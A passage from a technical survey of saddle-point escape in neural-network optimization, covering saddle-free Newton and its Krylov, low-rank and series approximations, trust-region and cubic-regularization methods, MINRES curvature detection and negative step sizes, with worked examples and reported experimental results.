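At displacement d along a direction of negative curvature λ, the gradient component is λd. The saddle-free Newton method divides this by |λ| and reverses the sign, which gives a step of d. Each full step therefore doubles the displacement, however weak the curvature, and growth from 10⁻⁶ to 1 takes 20 steps. With a curvature of −0.01 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies the displacement by only 1.001 per step and needs about 13,800 steps for the same growth.

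Implementations usually add a damping constant α to the eigenvalues of |H|, which slows the escape from a saddle along directions of weak negative curvature. With damping, each step multiplies the displacement from the saddle along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ by 1 + |λ|/(|λ| + α).

| Method, for curvature −0.01 | Growth per step | Steps from 10⁻⁶ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | 1.001 | 13,823 |
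| Saddle-free Newton, α = 1 | 1.0099 | 1,403 |
| Saddle-free Newton, α = 0.1 | 1.091 | 159 |
| Saddle-free Newton, α = 0.01 | 1.5 | 35 |
| Saddle-free Newton, no damping | 2 | 20 |

Damping slows saddle-free Newton much less than it slows damped Newton, because |H| + αI is positive definite for every positive α, so α can be small. On the loss 5x² − y² + 0.005z², where damped Newton took 970 steps to reduce z to 1% of its initial value, saddle-free Newton can use α = 0.001. It then reduces z to less than 1% in two steps, while y almost doubles at each step.

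*A Newton-Based Method for Nonconvex Optimization with Fast Evasion of Saddle Points* (Paternain, Mokhtari and Ribeiro, 2017) distinguishes two reasons why escape from a saddle can be slow. The starting point may lie very close to the directions that lead into the saddle, or the negative curvature may be weak. Gradient descent works well in the first case. If the negative curvature is as strong as the positive, it escapes in about 67 steps from a displacement of 10⁻²⁰. If the negative curvature is 100,000 times weaker, it needs more than 100,000 steps even from a displacement of 0.1, while saddle-free Newton needs four.

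Paternain and colleagues also prove a version of this result for losses that are not quadratic. Their algorithm replaces any eigenvalue smaller in size than a floor m with m, and it chooses the step length by a line search. Let g₋ be the part of the gradient along the saddle's directions of negative curvature, and let ρ limit how fast the Hessian can change. Near the saddle, one step gives

‖g₋(new)‖ ≥ 2‖g₋‖ − (5ρ/2m²)‖g‖².

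The last term accounts for changes in the Hessian along the way. If g₋ is large enough at the start, this part of the gradient grows by a factor of at least 3/2 per step until the method has left the neighborhood. A millionfold increase then takes at most 35 steps. If g₋ is too small, the guarantee fails, so the algorithm adds random noise to the parameters when the gradient is tiny and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

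The size of the neighborhood depends on the curvature, although the factor of 3/2 does not. The proof covers points where the gradient norm is below about m²/(10ρ), and m must be less than half the weakest curvature at any minimum or saddle. Making that curvature 100 times weaker lowers the gradient threshold 10,000-fold. The bound on the number of steps spent outside these neighborhoods also grows as 1/m⁵. These are worst-case limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the whole descent is independent of weak curvature.

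The theorem excludes degenerate saddles, although the undamped method can leave some of them quickly. On the monkey saddle x³ − 3xy², both Hessian eigenvalues have size 6r at a distance r from the origin, so |H| is 6r times the identity matrix. The gradient has length 3r², so each step moves a distance of r/2 in the direction of steepest descent. Along the floor of a valley, r grows by half at each step and goes from 0.001 to 1 in 18 steps. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 takes about 3,300 steps to cover the same distance.

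The three-weight loss ½(abc − 1)² behaves similarly. From a = b = c = 0.5, exact Newton steps shrink the weights toward the saddle at zero. Saddle-free steps take all three weights to 0.82, then 1.32, then 1.14, approaching the minimum at 1. The escape from the saddle is exponential because |H| shrinks to zero there along with the gradient. A matrix that stays invertible at the saddle could not produce this escape. A floor or a damping constant therefore removes the advantage once the curvature falls well below it.

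### The Krylov version

An exact saddle-free step requires every eigenvalue and eigenvector of the Hessian. For larger networks, Dauphin and colleagues restrict the calculation to a Krylov subspace with k dimensions:

1. Starting from the gradient, the algorithm multiplies repeatedly by H and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This is the Lanczos method. The last place in the subspace goes to the previous update direction.
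2. If V is the matrix whose columns are these vectors, the algorithm computes the small matrix VᵀHV. It saves the products with H from the first stage, so this costs little extra.
3. It finds the eigenvalues of the small matrix and replaces them with their absolute values.
4. It takes several damped steps within the subspace and picks the damping constant for each by minimizing the loss. It does not recompute the Hessian between these steps.

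The gradient is the first of the k vectors that span the subspace, so the method keeps the full downhill direction. For a million parameters and k = 500, the vectors take up 2 gigabytes, 1/2,000 of the space needed for the full Hessian.

Taking absolute values after projecting H onto a subspace can give a different matrix from projecting |H|, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in the projection. On 5x² − y², for example, the curvature of H along (1, √5) is zero, while that of |H| is about 3.3. In a subspace containing only that direction, the undamped step would be infinite. The problem disappears when the subspace contains the relevant eigenvectors. A large Krylov subspace approximately contains those with the strongest curvatures.

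### The 2014 experiments

The first test compared exact saddle-free Newton with damped Newton and stochastic gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer. Pascanu and colleagues used 5, 25 and 50 hidden units and the same reduced MNIST images as in the search for critical points. Dauphin and colleagues added CIFAR-10. For each step, both Newton methods used the whole dataset and whichever of six damping constants between 0.00001 and 1 lowered the loss most. The settings for stochastic gradient descent were the best of about 80 random choices.

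With the smallest network, all three methods reached similar training errors. With 50 hidden units, saddle-free Newton did much better than the other two. The most negative Hessian eigenvalue also became much smaller in magnitude under saddle-free Newton but stayed fairly large under the other methods. Pascanu and colleagues inferred that those methods had stopped near saddles.

The largest of the six damping constants, 1, was too small for damped Newton wherever the curvature fell below −1, while saddle-free Newton works with any of them. The training curves also show progress per pass through the data, not per unit of computing time, and a saddle-free step on the largest network requires computing the eigenvalues of a matrix with about 30 million entries.

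The second test used an autoencoder with seven hidden layers on full-size MNIST images. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Dauphin and colleagues continued from there with the Krylov version and 500 subspace vectors, and the error fell quickly to 0.57. Martens had obtained the previous best, 0.69, with Hessian-free optimization.

This result shows that the network could still improve where gradient descent had stalled, but not that the obstacle was a saddle. Hessian-free optimization did not start from that point, so the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the starting point.

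The saddle-free run also seems to have stopped with a gradient length of about 1, so its endpoint was neither a minimum nor a saddle. Its lower error is therefore evidence that it descended faster, but not that it converged. Frye and colleagues suggest that the run entered a gradient-flat region, or that enough of the gradient lay along directions of zero curvature to slow it. In such a region, damping keeps the step from shrinking to zero, as it does in damped Gauss-Newton, but the quadratic model gives a poor estimate of how far to move, which could still slow the method.

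The third network was a recurrent network with 120 hidden units, trained to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Stochastic gradient descent again stalled, and switching to saddle-free Newton reduced the error markedly. Unlike the autoencoder test, this one also tried another second-order method from the same point, in the unsuccessful damped truncated Newton run described earlier. Dauphin and colleagues found fewer negative eigenvalues at the final parameters than where gradient descent had stalled, but they measured them only within the Krylov subspace, not for the full Hessian.

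### Square roots instead of eigenvalues

The Krylov version must keep all k vectors in memory. *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization* avoids this by using the fact that |H| is the positive square root of H². Squaring H squares its eigenvalues, so taking the positive square root gives their absolute values. An algorithm can multiply a vector by H² with two Hessian-vector products, so the remaining difficulty is taking the square root without storing a matrix.

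The paper treats this as a differential equation. Let A be H², rescaled so that its eigenvalues are small enough, and let x(0) = g. The solution of

x′(t) = −½(tA + (1 − t)I)⁻¹(I − A)x(t)

reaches A^(1/2)g at t = 1. Up to the scale factor, this is |H|g. Solving H²s = −|H|g by conjugate gradients then gives the saddle-free step, because dividing |H|g by H² leaves |H|⁻¹g.

The method stores only a few vectors, but each update requires a lot of computation. The paper estimates about 20 steps for the differential equation and up to 250 conjugate gradient iterations for each linear system. At two Hessian-vector products per iteration, one update could take 10,000 products or more. Squaring H also squares the ratio of its largest to smallest curvature, which slows conjugate gradients. The paper reports no experiments, so it shows that the algorithm is possible but not that it is practical.

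### Keeping only the strongest curvature

*Inexact Newton Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2019) proposed a low-rank form of saddle-free Newton. *Low Rank Saddle Free Newton* (O'Leary-Roseberry, Alger and Ghattas, 2020) developed and tested it further. The algorithm multiplies H by a block of random vectors and extracts the r eigenvectors with the strongest curvature. The products in a block can run in parallel, whereas Lanczos products must run one after another. The step then divides the gradient component along each retained eigenvector by |λ| + α, and the rest of the gradient by α.

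The low-rank version of saddle-free Newton works when the curvature outside the retained directions is weak. O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues tested it on the Michalewicz function, a 100-dimensional surface with steep valleys. From ten starting points, exact saddle-free Newton reached an average value of −24.3 in 100 steps, compared with −0.3 for Newton's method and −2.8 for gradient descent. The low-rank version reached −4.4 with 20 eigenvectors, −19.4 with 50 and −22.1 with 80.

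On the ten-dimensional Rosenbrock function, exact Newton and exact saddle-free Newton both converged in 15 steps, but keeping only nine of the ten eigenvectors gave very poor results. The omitted curvature on this function can be as strong as the largest one. If it is 100 and α is 0.01, a full step multiplies the displacement along the omitted direction by −9,999. O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues report similar difficulties in training variational autoencoders, whose Hessians also have many strong eigenvalues.

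In their largest experiment, they adapted ResNet-50, an image network already trained on a large dataset, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks had 22 and 28 million parameters. Each step used 32 images for the gradient and 8 for the Hessian, along with 40 eigenvectors. The methods had equal computing budgets, measured in network evaluations.

| Method | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy |
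|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 91.5% | 69.2% |
| Adam | 91.5% | 69.0% |
| Low-rank saddle-free Newton | 93.8% | 75.7% |

These are averages over five random seeds, but on CIFAR-10 the low-rank method diverged at the start with one seed, and O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues replaced that seed with another. The comparison leaves out running time because their code was not optimized.

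Dividing by |λ| + α may have produced the improvement by holding back movement along the strongest curvatures and allowing longer gradient steps along the rest. This is more likely than fast escape from regions of mixed curvature, which O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation, because their step size makes such escape doubtful along the 40 retained directions. Their best step size was 0.00001, so each step could increase a displacement along negative curvature by at most 0.001%. One low-rank step takes 672 network evaluations, which allows about 3,700 steps in the run's 50 passes through the data. A displacement from a saddle could therefore grow by less than 4% along those directions over the whole run.

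The small step size was a response to mini-batch noise. Suppose the gradient component along some direction has an error of 0.01 and the curvature there is 0.0001. Dividing by the curvature alone produces an error of 100 in the step. With a damping constant of 0.01, the error is about 1. O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues prove bounds with the same pattern, in which the effect of gradient noise grows with the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue for Newton's method and with 1/α for the low-rank method. Errors in the Hessian add a term proportional to the size of the gradient. Damping limits the effect of noise, but it also removes the fast escape along directions of weak negative curvature.

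### A series for the inverse square root

Oldewage, Clarke and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Series of Hessian-Vector Products for Tractable Saddle-Free Newton Optimisation of Neural Networks*, approximate the complete matrix |H|⁻¹ instead of a few of its eigenvectors. They start from the binomial series for (1 − z)^(−1/2) and replace z with I − H²/V, which gives

|H|⁻¹g = (1/√V) Σ cₖ(I − H²/V)ᵏg,

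where the sum starts at k = 0, c₀ = 1 and each later coefficient is cₖ = cₖ₋₁(2k − 1)/(2k). Each new term requires two Hessian-vector products. If V is greater than the largest eigenvalue of H², every truncation of the series is positive definite and so gives a descent direction. Oldewage and colleagues estimate V from ‖H²g‖/‖g‖, which is cheap but can be too low.

Truncating the series causes the largest relative error where the curvature is weak. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, successive terms shrink by a factor close to 1 − λ²/V, which is almost 1 if λ is small. With 20 terms, the most that Oldewage and colleagues allowed, the plain series multiplies a gradient component by at most 5.0/√V. If √V equals the strongest curvature, the method treats every direction as if it had at least a fifth of that curvature. With V = 100 and a curvature of −0.01, a displacement from the saddle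 takes about 2,760 full steps to grow from 10⁻⁶ to 1, compared with 20 for the exact method.

A standard technique for accelerating series reduces this error. On a random 100-by-100 Hessian, however, no accelerated series came close to the exact step, even with 1,000 terms. Oldewage and colleagues also prove that their method escapes saddles as fast as exact saddle-free Newton, but the proof assumes the series has converged.

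The experiments covered four problems with 50 random seeds each, after a search over 100 combinations of settings for each optimizer. UCI Energy, a small regression task, used a network with about 1,000 parameters, so |H| could also be computed exactly. Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) used a network with one hidden layer, and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18. The adaptive versions use K-FAC's rules for choosing the step size, momentum and damping. The table gives median training losses.

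| Method | UCI Energy | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact saddle-free Newton | 0.00050 | – | – | – |
| Exact, adaptive | 0.00049 | – | – | – |
| Series | 0.0065 | 0.237 | 0.157 | 1.275 |
| Series, adaptive | 0.0010 | 0.233 | 0.476 | 0.761 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.0019 | 0.276 | 0.198 | 0.987 |
| Adam | 0.00066 | 0.243 | 0.208 | 0.011 |
| K-FAC, adaptive | 0.00071 | 0.096 | 0.007 | 0.015 |

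On UCI Energy, exact Newton diverged, while exact saddle-free Newton reached lower training losses than any other method. Taking the absolute values of its eigenvalues therefore made the Hessian usable from a random start. The non-adaptive version still made slower progress than Adam and K-FAC, even per step.

The series method did not consistently beat Adam or K-FAC. On CIFAR-10, its training loss was more than 60 times Adam's. Its median test loss there was the lowest, at 1.50 compared with 3.80 for Adam, but Adam had fitted the training images almost perfectly and did badly on new ones. On SVHN, Adam had the lowest test loss and K-FAC the lowest training loss.

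With the tuned settings, the non-adaptive results on the ResNets are hardly a test of saddle-free Newton. For SVHN, the search chose a single term, which makes the step −(η/√V)g, so the algorithm was gradient descent with momentum and a step size that varied with V. For CIFAR-10, it chose two terms, which scale weakly curved directions by at most 1.5 times as much as the most strongly curved direction. The adaptive version used five terms on both datasets.

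Oldewage and colleagues attribute the gap to truncation and rounding. Adding terms to the series improved results on UCI Energy but did not always help on the larger problems, because repeated multiplication by a poorly scaled Hessian can make the series diverge in practice. K-FAC can also average its small matrices over many mini-batches, which the series method cannot do because it never stores a matrix. Oldewage and colleagues suggest applying the series to one layer at a time, which would make the matrices smaller and allow averaging.

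A better approximation might not close the gap completely, because |H| still contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs. Best McKay and colleagues blamed these derivatives for the failure of their modified Newton method.

### Diagonal approximations to |H|

Equilibration, which Dauphin, de Vries and Bengio applied to neural networks in 2015, takes much less computation and keeps one number per parameter. It divides each gradient component by the length of the corresponding row of H. That length is the square root of a diagonal entry of H², whereas |H| is the square root of the whole matrix H². If v is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the average square of each entry of Hv is the squared length of the corresponding row of H, so a few Hessian-vector products are enough to estimate the row lengths.

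At the saddle of the two-weight network, H has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Its diagonal is zero, so a method that divides by the diagonal of H fails. Both rows have length 1, and |H| is the identity matrix, so equilibration gives the exact saddle-free step. Equilibration works less well when the strongly curved directions mix several parameters. If a valley with curvatures 100 and 1 runs at 45 degrees to the axes, both rows of H have length 70.7, so equilibration rescales the two parameters equally and leaves the ratio of the curvatures at 100 to 1.

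Adaptive methods can approximate |H| without computing second derivatives. Near a critical point, the gradient g is approximately Hd, where d is the displacement from that point. If the displacements are spread equally in all directions with variance σ², the average of ggᵀ is σ²H², and its square root is σ|H|. Full-matrix AdaGrad divides the gradient by the square root of a sum of these products, so under this assumption it steps in the saddle-free direction. Adam keeps only the diagonal of these products, which corresponds to equilibration.

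The assumption is strong because training quickly reduces displacements along strongly curved directions, so they don't stay equally spread, and because much of each gradient is noise when mini-batches are small. Adam's scaling can then differ greatly from |H|. Frye and colleagues argue that this difference can help. In a gradient-flat region, the quadratic model gives little information about how far to move along the gradient, while Adam enlarges the gradient components that are small and change slowly. They suggest that Adam and K-FAC may therefore be preferable to exact second-order methods in such regions, even if the amount of computation is ignored.

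## Remedies that move along negative curvature

Any method whose step is −ηP⁻¹g, including saddle-free Newton, stops where the gradient g is zero, even at a maximum. At such a point, a small step either way along an eigenvector of the Hessian H with a negative eigenvalue still lowers the loss. Some methods step along that eigenvector. Others keep the full quadratic model, including its negative curvature, and limit the step length so that the model has a lowest point among the allowed steps.

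### The trust-region subproblem

A trust-region method minimizes the quadratic model within a ball of radius Δ around the current parameters:

minimize gᵀs + ½sᵀHs, subject to ‖s‖ ≤ Δ.

A step s solves this problem exactly if some μ ≥ 0 satisfies

(H + μI)s = −g,

where H + μI has no negative eigenvalues and μ is zero unless the step reaches the edge of the ball. The solution is therefore a damped Newton step whose damping constant depends on the radius. If H has a negative eigenvalue, μ is at least as large as the size of the most negative one. On 5x² − y², starting from (1, 0.1) with a radius of 1, μ is about 2.34 and the step is about (−0.81, 0.59). It lowers the loss from 4.99 to −0.29, while the Newton step lands on the saddle.

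At (1, 0) the gradient is (10, 0), so a damped Newton step never changes y. The trust-region step does, because μ is exactly 2 and H + 2I has a zero eigenvalue along y, which leaves the y component of the step free. Choosing that component so that the step reaches the edge of the ball gives a step of (−0.83, 0.55) or (−0.83, −0.55). At the saddle, the trust-region step is (0, 1) or (0, −1).

Let λ be the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian. A step of length Δ along its eigenvector, with the sign chosen so that the slope along the step is not positive, lowers the quadratic model by at least ½|λ|Δ². The exact minimizer of the model within radius Δ does at least as well, even if the gradient is zero. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, the model's error is at most MΔ³/6, which is no more than half the predicted decrease when Δ is at most 1.5|λ|/M. Trust-region methods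 shrink the radius only when the loss falls by much less than predicted, so near a strict saddle they keep a radius large enough to escape.

*A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension* (Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an exact solution can require as many Hessian-vector products as there are parameters. Most implementations instead use truncated conjugate gradients, which needs one product per iteration. If this solver encounters negative curvature or reaches the edge of the trust region, it follows its current direction to the edge and stops. It therefore loses the exact solution's guarantee. For example, from (1, 0) with a radius above 1, the solver searches only along x and moves to (0, 0), where the gradient is zero and the method stops.

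### Randomizing the solver

Dragomir and colleagues restore the guarantee by starting the solver from a random vector, typically of length 10⁻⁶, instead of zero. Conjugate gradients remove this noise as they converge near a minimum, but near a saddle each iteration enlarges the noise's component along negative curvature. From (1, 0), the first step ends close to the saddle but not on it, and a later step follows the negative curvature to the edge of the ball. The algorithm also adds one gradient step at the edge, because the solver can reach the edge along a direction that barely lowers the loss.

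With high probability, the method converges to a local minimum, and the number of Hessian-vector products it needs grows logarithmically with the number of parameters. The proof requires every Hessian eigenvalue at every critical point to be at least a fixed distance from zero. Each step evaluates the loss and the gradient at most once each and uses at most two more Hessian-vector products than the solver has iterations.

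No deterministic method can match this dependence on n. Dragomir and colleagues prove this by answering an algorithm's queries as if the loss were a round bowl, ½‖θ‖². Each query involves one point and one direction for a Hessian-vector product, so K queries explore at most 2K directions. With 2K + 1 parameters, at least one direction remains unexplored, and the loss could curve downward along it. In the worst case, a deterministic method would need about half a million queries for a network with a million parameters.

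The experiments covered matrix approximation and synthetic problems, one of them with 100,000 parameters, but no neural networks. Randomization made a difference only when the method started exactly on a saddle. From other starts, even close ones, the ordinary method escaped about as well. The assumption about eigenvalues also excludes most networks. Even the two-weight network violates it, because its minima form a curve.

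### Cubic regularization

Cubic regularization, which Nesterov and Polyak introduced in 2006, replaces the ball with a penalty on long steps. Each step minimizes

gᵀs + ½sᵀHs + (M/6)‖s‖³,

where M again limits how fast the Hessian changes. The cubic term covers the largest possible error of the quadratic model, so a step that lowers this function lowers the loss by at least as much. Setting the derivative to zero gives

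(H + ½M‖s‖I)s = −g.

*A MINRES-based Linesearch Algorithm for Nonconvex Optimization with Non-positive Curvature Detection* (Zeng, Milzarek and colleagues, 2026) presents this method as a damped Newton step whose damping constant is proportional to the step's length. At the minimizer, the damped matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the step is at least 2|λ|/M long, where λ is the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue. If the gradient is zero, the step has exactly this length and lowers the loss by at least 2|λ|³/(3M²).

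Rowan's circle is a one-variable example. Up to scale and a constant, its loss is cos φ, where φ is the angle from the maximum. The third derivative never exceeds 1 in size, so M = 1 is valid. At φ = 0, the gradient is 0 and the curvature is −1, so the method chooses a step s that minimizes −½s² + |s|³/6, which is either 2 or −2. Taking the positive step gives the following run.

| Step | Angle φ | Distance from the minimum | Loss |
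|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.14 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.14 | −0.416 |
| 2 | 2.995 | 0.146 | −0.989 |
| 3 | 3.133 | 0.0086 | −0.99996 |
| 4 | 3.1416 | 0.00004 | −1.00000 |

Where Newton's method would return to the maximum, cubic regularization leaves it in one step and then converges quadratically to the minimum.

The general guarantee rests on three inequalities. After a step s, the new gradient is at most M‖s‖² long, the new Hessian has no eigenvalue below −1.5M‖s‖, and the loss has fallen by at least M‖s‖³/12. A long step therefore makes progress, while a short one ends where both the gradient and any negative curvature are small. If the loss can fall by at most D in total, then after about 12D√M/ε^(3/2) steps the method has reached a point where

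‖g‖ ≤ ε and every eigenvalue of H is at least −1.5√(Mε).

Such a point is an approximate second-order stationary point, and most of the theory in this area aims at finding one.

The drawback of cubic regularization is that solving its subproblem exactly takes on the order of n³ operations. Zeng and colleagues describe a simpler rule by Mishchenko that sets the damping to √(C‖g‖), with C fixed, so each step requires solving only one linear system. Near a strict saddle, however, this damping shrinks to zero with the gradient, and the method is attracted to the saddle, as Newton's method is. In cubic regularization, the damping cannot fall below |λ|.

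### Steps along the most negative eigenvector

In *Exploiting Negative Curvature in Deterministic and Stochastic Optimization*, Curtis and Robinson use the eigenvector directly. Their simpler algorithm uses fixed step sizes and alternates between moving along the eigenvector of the most negative eigenvalue λ, for a distance proportional to |λ|, and moving along a descent direction such as −g. An eigenvector move of length 2|λ|/M gives the largest guaranteed decrease, 2|λ|³/(3M²), just as in cubic regularization at a critical point.

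Because the loss is bounded below, these decreases have a finite sum. The gradient therefore tends to zero and the negative curvature disappears in the limit. Unlike the theorem of Paternain and colleagues on saddle-free Newton, this proof allows zero eigenvalues.

A second algorithm compares the decreases guaranteed by a gradient step and by a step along the negative-curvature eigenvector, and takes only the step with the larger guarantee. A gradient step guarantees a decrease of ‖g‖²/(2L), where L is the largest curvature. With L = 10 and M = 1, an eigenvector step at a curvature of −2 guarantees a decrease of 5.3, so the algorithm takes it unless the gradient is longer than about 10. At a curvature of −0.01, the eigenvector step guarantees a decrease of less than a millionth, so the algorithm takes the gradient step unless the gradient is shorter than about 0.004. The algorithm therefore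 makes little use of weak negative curvature, unlike undamped saddle-free Newton.

Curtis and Robinson remark that earlier methods that move along negative curvature had never shown consistent gains in speed. Their second algorithm did better than related methods that follow only descent directions. A mini-batch version also improved neural network training somewhat, but they could not prove that it converges.

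### Detecting negative curvature inside a solver

Computing an eigenvector at every step adds work. Conjugate gradients can find negative curvature as a by-product, because the solver already computes pᵀHp for every search direction p. Dragomir and colleagues bound the number of Hessian-vector products this takes. Suppose the largest curvature is 100 and the starting residual's component along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue is a thousandth of the residual's length. Detecting a curvature of −1 then takes at most 55 products, and −0.01 at most 539. If the residual has no component along that eigenvector, the bound is infinite.

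MINRES (the minimal residual method) is an alternative solver that works even when H has negative eigenvalues. It searches for the step s that minimizes the length of the residual r = −g − Hs. The sign of rᵀHr can be read from numbers MINRES already computes, so testing for negative curvature takes no extra computation. The residual also satisfies gᵀr = −‖r‖², so it always points downhill. Starting from (1, 0.1) on 5x² − y², the residual after one iteration is about (−0.001, 0.24). This direction has negative curvature and points almost straight along y, away from the saddle.

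Zeng and colleagues build their 2026 algorithm on this property. If MINRES finds no negative curvature, the algorithm uses the lightly damped Newton step, or −g if the curvature along that step is too weak. Otherwise it moves along the residual, rescaled to the length of the gradient. Near a saddle this direction becomes very short, so the line search lengthens the step, doubling it in the experiments for as long as the loss keeps falling by at least

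σ(η|gᵀd| + ½η²|dᵀHd|),

where d is the direction, η the step size and σ a small constant.

A Newton-type method that uses MINRES to detect negative curvature provably converges to a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, even if the minima are not isolated. The proof assumes that the iterates keep returning near some point, that the loss satisfies a standard growth condition there, and that MINRES detects negative curvature infinitely often if it occurs infinitely often. The theorem does not bound the number of steps, and the algorithm stops if it lands exactly on a point with zero gradient. Each MINRES iteration takes one Hessian-vector product.

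Of the three algorithms from 2026, only this one has results on networks. Zeng and colleagues trained autoencoders on two image collections, with 1.7 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 million for STL-10. They started the weights at around 10⁻⁸, close to the all-zero network. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The conjugate residual method is closely related to MINRES, and the L-BFGS version with MINRES allows its curvature approximation to become negative.

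| Method | CIFAR-10 loss | Seconds | STL-10 loss | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton, MINRES | 0.0829 | 333 | 0.1247 | 169 |
| Newton, conjugate residuals | 0.0831 | 425 | 0.1292 | 231 |
| Newton, conjugate gradients | 0.0863 | 448 | 0.1254 | 212 |
| L-BFGS, MINRES | 0.0863 | 163 | 0.1265 | 101 |
| L-BFGS, Armijo line search | 0.0878 | 160 | 0.1345 | 80 |
| L-BFGS, Wolfe line search | 0.0876 | 499 | 0.1341 | 240 |

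Using negative curvature lowered the loss modestly in both families. The two ordinary L-BFGS methods never brought the gradient length below the target of 10⁻¹⁰, while the other methods did so in at least 97% of runs. The difference is smaller than these results suggest, because ordinary L-BFGS stopped at around 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

All these values are far below the cutoff that Frye and colleagues found necessary, so the runs ended at critical points or extremely close to them. The loss included a penalty that adds a curvature of 0.002 for every weight near zero, which removes many flat directions and probably made such small gradients attainable. The comparison doesn't include Adam or stochastic gradient descent, and without Hessian eigenvalues at the endpoints, it is unclear whether they were minima.

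### Negative step sizes

A much simpler idea is to reverse the Newton-type direction p whenever it points uphill. Shea and Schmidt (2024), in *Don't Be So Positive*, argue that the reversed direction points downhill and keeps all the curvature information, while damping turns the step toward the gradient and loses some of it.

Their line search extends the Wolfe conditions, a standard pair of tests for a step size η. The first requires a sufficient decrease,

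L(θ + ηp) ≤ L(θ) + c₁η gᵀp,

where c₁ is a small positive constant. The second requires the slope along p to have flattened to at most a fraction c₂ of its original size, without changing sign. If gᵀp is positive, η must be negative. In practice, the algorithm runs an ordinary Wolfe search along −p and changes the sign of the result. Shea and Schmidt prove that the gradient then tends to zero, provided that the angle between p and the gradient stays away from 90 degrees. The theorem does not say what kind of critical point the method approaches.

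On the function 5x² − y², the Newton step always points straight at the saddle point, so rescaling or reversing the step only moves along the line through the saddle point and the starting point. From (0.1, 1), the Newton step is uphill, and reversing it at full length leads to (0.2, 2). The loss falls from −0.95 to −3.8, but x doubles, whereas the original step would have reduced it to zero. Saddle-free Newton reverses only the y component and reaches (0, 2), where the loss is −4.

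From (1, 0.1), the Newton direction is already a descent direction, so its sign does not need reversing, and the full step onto the saddle satisfies both Wolfe conditions for the usual constants. With exact Newton directions, negative step sizes therefore help only where the loss is already below its value at the saddle.

The experiments used SR1, the quasi-Newton method that can store negative curvature. On a small medical dataset, SR1 with positive steps diverged almost immediately in networks with one, two and three hidden layers. When negative steps were allowed, SR1 reached a lower training error in 50 iterations than gradient descent, Adam or BFGS, and the advantage appeared to grow with depth.

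Shea and Schmidt then compared limited-memory versions on 14 datasets. A selection of the training errors follows.

| Dataset | Adam | L-BFGS | SR1 | SR1, damped | SR1, negative steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 0.212 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.216 | 0.211 |
| gisette | 0.171 | 0.395 | 0.395 | unfinished | 0.050 |
| leukemia | 0.001 | 0.160 | 0.160 | unfinished | 0.064 |
| madelon | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 0.396 |
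| splice | 0.260 | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.195 |
| w8a | 0.066 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

SR1 with negative steps had the lowest error on seven datasets and tied for lowest on two. Adam was best on four and damped SR1 on one. Damped SR1 did not finish on three datasets because this implementation computed all the eigenvalues at every step. SR1 with negative steps had a lower error than damped SR1 on ten of the other 11, often by a small margin.

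These results support negative steps as a repair for SR1 that takes little computation. They are weaker evidence for Shea and Schmidt's explanation that BFGS has high errors because it ignores negative curvature. Gradient descent uses no curvature information, yet it had a lower error than L-BFGS on ten of the 14 datasets.

### Penalizing negative curvature

Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, change the loss instead of the step. They add a slightly smoothed penalty proportional to the sum of the squared negative Hessian eigenvalues, then follow the gradient of the penalized loss. At a strict saddle of the original loss, this gradient is usually nonzero because the most negative eigenvalue changes with position, so the method moves toward weaker negative curvature.

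The proof covers continuous motion, not discrete steps. It shows that the method converges, at a rate the user chooses, to points where the gradient is almost zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Among other conditions, the penalty must not be too strong, and its gradient must never cancel the gradient of the loss along the path. Each step requires derivatives of the Hessian and on the order of n³ operations to compute the Hessian's eigenvalues, where n is the number of parameters.

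The most negative eigenvalue must also have a nonzero gradient at every strict saddle. Mudrik and colleagues expect this to hold for a generic loss, but it can fail when the loss is symmetric. On 5x² − y² the eigenvalues are constant, so the penalty has no effect on the direction of motion. In the two-weight network, changing the sign of both weights leaves the loss unchanged, so the eigenvalue's gradient is zero at the saddle a = b = 0, and the method stays there if it starts there.

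Neither test problem was a neural network. One was a matrix factorization with 50 parameters and adjustable negative curvature at the main saddle. When that curvature was −0.001, the method reached a second-order point from all 2,000 random starts within 10 units of simulated time, while gradient descent reached one from 53% of them within 1,000 units. The times are not comparable, because the new method divides its speed by the length of the gradient and so moves faster where the slope is small. Gradient descent with the same rescaling would also have sped up near the saddle.

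### Second-order points with a high loss

According to the summary in *Continuized Nesterov Momentum Achieves the O(ε^{-7/4}) Complexity in Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Hermant, Aujol and colleagues, 2026), the best algorithms find an approximate second-order point with high probability, using a number of gradients and Hessian-vector products that grows as ε^(−7/4) times a logarithm of n/ε. For ε = 10⁻⁴, ε^(−7/4) alone is 10 million. This is a worst-case figure and does not indicate how low the loss will be.

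Poor local minima pass the second-order test at any tolerance. They include the dead-unit minima of ReLU networks and the all-zero networks that weight decay turns into minima. In the second test problem of Mudrik and colleagues, for example, which has only two variables, their method started near a saddle with a loss of 0.065 and ended at a local minimum with a loss of 0.019, although the global minimum is 0.

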